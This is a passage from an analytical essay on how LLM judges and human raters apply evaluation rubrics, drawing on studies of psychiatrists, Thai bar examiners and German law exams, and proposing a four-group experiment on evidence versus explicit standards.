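But a judge can't use reasoning to supply a rule that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, read 200 pairs of responses with conflicting strengths, each in both orders. Without a rule for trade-offs, it declared a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. With an explicit rule to withhold a verdict, it never declared a winner. The output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

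A judge that picks whichever response wins on more criteria may often agree with people. In HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons, people judged two responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. When three criteria favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other, the overall choice went against the majority of criteria in 28 of 723 cases (3.9%). We therefore couldn't tell from a judge's agreement with people that it had invented this rule itself.

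The exceptions seem to depend on which criterion is outvoted. By Pan and colleagues' counts, people went against the majority in 6.2% of cases when the outvoted criterion was trust, ethics and safety, and in 2.8% when it was another criterion. These figures suggest that people don't give every criterion equal weight, though each is based on only 14 exceptions.

A judge given an explicit rule for trade-offs must still decide how well each response does on each criterion. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs from MultiPref in which all four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. Under the explicit rule, none of these pairs should have had a winner, but GPT-6.1-sol picked one in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It applied the rule correctly each time but scored the criteria differently from the human raters.

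Human raters differ from one another in the same way. Pan and colleagues studied 2,707 comparisons in which one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When they used a rater's own scores for the criteria, the rater's overall choice differed from the response that won on the criteria in 0.6% of cases. When they used the average scores of the other three raters, this rose to 28.8%. The comparisons involved no trade-offs, so disagreement over trade-offs can't explain the increase. Part of it may come from raters who liked a response overall and therefore scored it highly on everything, which would make their own scores match their choice unusually well.

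### Same criteria, different readings

Experts can also interpret the same written criterion differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions, after a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences.

The psychiatrists still agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations of 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from noise or differences between raters.

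The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covered how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.82 and another 2.13. In interviews, the stricter one said a response had to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high score. The more lenient one accepted a response if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

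The paper describes this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. But a more specific criterion, such as "the response states that it comes from an AI", would probably have made the psychiatrists' ratings much more similar, even if they never agreed on what an AI should say. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have settled the conflict, at least for the purpose of the rating.

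Some of the paper's statistics make the conflict look more systematic than it may be. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the responses that the lenient one gave a 4, but also to 92% of all responses, so the 96% would have been high even if their ratings were unrelated.

In a Thai study, raters with the same standard and evidence split over a question the standard left open. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three bar examiners and 26 LLM judges score 15 answers to a mock bar exam, 12 written by people and three by Claude Opus 4.6. Every rater received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

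On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. On the other, alpha was −0.34, which is worse than chance. Three of the five answers to that question reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that justified it. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 point, and one with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. The regulation doesn't specify which category applies when the decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

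None of the 26 LLM judges reproduced the strict reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, averaging 2.33 on the three answers, while 22 judges scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that LLM judges converge on the majority reading. But the three judges they studied most closely gave seven of their nine scores as 5.5 or 6, a range the regulation reserves for merely acceptable reasoning. These judges therefore mostly scored between the strict and lenient readings, though closer to the lenient one.

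With only three examiners, the "majority" is two people, and the study can't show which reading is right. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 15 answers. The examiners' alpha across all 15 was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

### How a judge's values enter through a vague criterion

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model that has to apply a term with several legitimate meanings can collapse the ambiguity, picking one meaning and bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the matter.

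A definition can remove only some of the problem. "Harmful", for example, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a rubric limits it to emotional harm, the judge still has to decide how upsetting a response must be to count. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first problem ambiguity and the second vagueness.

One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a rubric OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Suppose a judge has to check whether a response about immigration covers all legitimate viewpoints. If the judge considers one viewpoint illegitimate, it will pass a response that omits it, and the score sheet will show only that the response met the criterion. The researchers call this normative smuggling, because the judge's values decide the result while the verdict looks like a neutral application of the rubric.

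They argue that agreement between judges can make the problem harder to see. In earlier work they cite, models applying a rule about "humanity's benefit" disagreed in 85% of scenarios. If they had all agreed, the term would have been just as open to interpretation, but nobody would have noticed.

Human raters also fill gaps in a rubric with their own values, as the psychiatrists did. But when a developer hires several raters, their disagreement may expose the gap, whereas a single LLM judge may apply the same reading to every response. As one remedy, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe giving the judge several paraphrases of a policy and sending any case with inconsistent verdicts back to people. This would catch cases where the verdict changes with the wording, but not those where the judge consistently applies one contestable reading.

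More specific criteria leave less room for the judge's values to affect the score, but they can penalize good responses that take an unexpected approach. Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined MoReBench, which scores responses to moral dilemmas against rubrics written by philosophers, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* The benchmark's instructions require criteria to be general, but 44% of the rubrics did not meet this requirement. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote them to comply, the same responses scored an average of 18.4 points higher.

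That increase shows that the wording of a standard can shift scores substantially, but not that the original scores were too low, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet.

### Evidence or a standard?

The choice between evidence and a standard should depend on why raters differ. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly. The table applies it to the answer about the Moon.

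| Why the raters differ | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | One rater thinks the Moon doesn't rotate | Evidence |
| Different criteria | One rater thinks the answer has to mention tides | A list of what the answer must contain |
| Different priorities | One rater puts completeness first, the other brevity | Weights or a rule for trade-offs |
| Vague criterion | Both want an answer "for beginners" but imagine different beginners | A more specific criterion or scored examples |

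The Thai results fit this account well. The three LLM judges studied most closely all mentioned the missing provision in their explanations, and all the raters had a model answer that relied on it. The examiners disagreed about how much the omission mattered, so more evidence probably would not have made them agree, but a sentence in the regulation could have settled the question.

German law exams also support it. In one study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 answers. They had a model solution but no marking scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. So the graders differed widely even though they knew what a correct solution looked like.

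The AI debates about COVID-19 made both mainstream and sceptical raters more accurate, as the account predicts for factual disputes, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups stayed at about two percentage points. Evidence also doesn't always correct false beliefs. Some raters became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online.

A standard has to be detailed enough to settle the point on which raters differ. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition didn't improve agreement, but detailed guidelines raised it greatly. Even a judge with plenty of guidance can go wrong. In a Polish test, the judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, but gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written judgments that the examiners had failed for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. Nagl suggests defining in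 advance which errors should fail an answer, but nobody tested whether such a rule would have changed the judge's scores.

Some biases don't come from the rater's beliefs or standards. If a rater favours whichever response comes first, evidence about the topic won't help, and a list of criteria can help only if it makes the rater look more carefully. Changing the order of the responses is a more direct remedy.

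Explicit standards have a better record than evidence of making raters agree, particularly when the standard is specific to the task. There is less reason to think they help raters spot factual errors, because a rule to fail inaccurate responses is of little use to someone who can't tell which responses are inaccurate.

Another study in Nagl's review comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested LLM judges on German law exams, giving them a grading scheme, a sample solution, both or neither. For GPT-5, the scheme improved agreement with human graders more than the sample solution did, and using both improved it most. The review lists weighted kappas that rose from 0.31 with neither to 0.60 with guidance for criminal law, and from 0.58 to 0.91 for public law.

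These results favour the standard, but not decisively. The same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, which the account above doesn't predict. There were only 87 exam scripts, 16 of them from the public law exam. A sample solution also mixes evidence and standard, because it contains legal facts and shows what kind of answer the examiner wanted.

### A four-group experiment

A preliminary search found no experiment that tested the effects of evidence and an explicit standard on human raters, separately and together. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning raters to receive evidence, an explicit standard, both, or neither.

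Suppose 200 supporters and 200 opponents of nuclear power rate AI responses that argue for it. The raters are split into four groups of 100, each with 50 supporters and 50 opponents. Half the responses contain a planted factual error, and the raters decide whether each response should pass. The evidence is a set of facts about nuclear power. The standard is "Fail a response if it contains a factual error. Do not fail it for leaving out an argument."

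The researchers would measure accuracy and the gap. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that correctly pass a sound response or fail a flawed one. The gap is the difference between the supporters' and the opponents' overall pass rates. The numbers in this table are invented, and each pair gives the supporters' rate first.

| Group | Sound responses passed | Flawed responses passed | Average accuracy | Gap |
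|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% / 60% | 60% / 30% | 65% | 30 points |
| Evidence | 90% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 75% | 30 points |
| Standard | 90% / 90% | 60% / 50% | 67.5% | 5 points |
| Both | 90% / 90% | 20% / 10% | 87.5% | 5 points |

In this example, the evidence helps both sides spot errors, but the opponents still fail many sound responses for leaving out arguments against nuclear power. The standard stops the opponents from failing responses for this reason but doesn't help anyone find errors. The standard would therefore narrow the gap between the two sides far more than the evidence would, but the evidence would improve accuracy more.

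Evidence adds 10 points of accuracy without the standard (75 − 65) and 20 points with it (87.5 − 67.5). The fourth group is needed to see this, because testing evidence and the standard separately would not show whether they work better together.

A smaller gap can hide a new bias. Without help, the two sides pass an average of 45% of the flawed responses. With the standard alone they pass 55%, so they agree more because the opponents have become as lenient as the supporters. A rule to pass everything would remove the gap completely but leave accuracy at 50%. Similarly, in the Thai study, the three LLM judges studied most closely had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The LLM judges agreed more partly because none of them took the strict side, which doesn't show that the strict side was wrong.

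Reading a briefing or a rule takes time and may make people more careful, so the other groups in the experiment should read an unrelated text of the same length. Some of the evidence should also be wrong, to show whether raters check it or simply accept it.

The number of raters limits how small an effect the experiment could detect. If individual pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap in each group has a standard error of √(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points. The difference between two groups' gaps then has a standard error of about 5.7 points and a 95% margin of error of about 11. The experiment could reliably detect the gap falling from 30 points to 5, but not from 30 to 25.

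The answer key also has to be fair to both sides. If a supporter of nuclear power wrote the standard and the answer key, raters could score well by adopting that person's view. Planted errors reduce this risk because supporters and opponents can check them against the same sources before the experiment begins. An answer key is much harder to write for qualities such as empathy or political balance, where people disagree about what a good response is.
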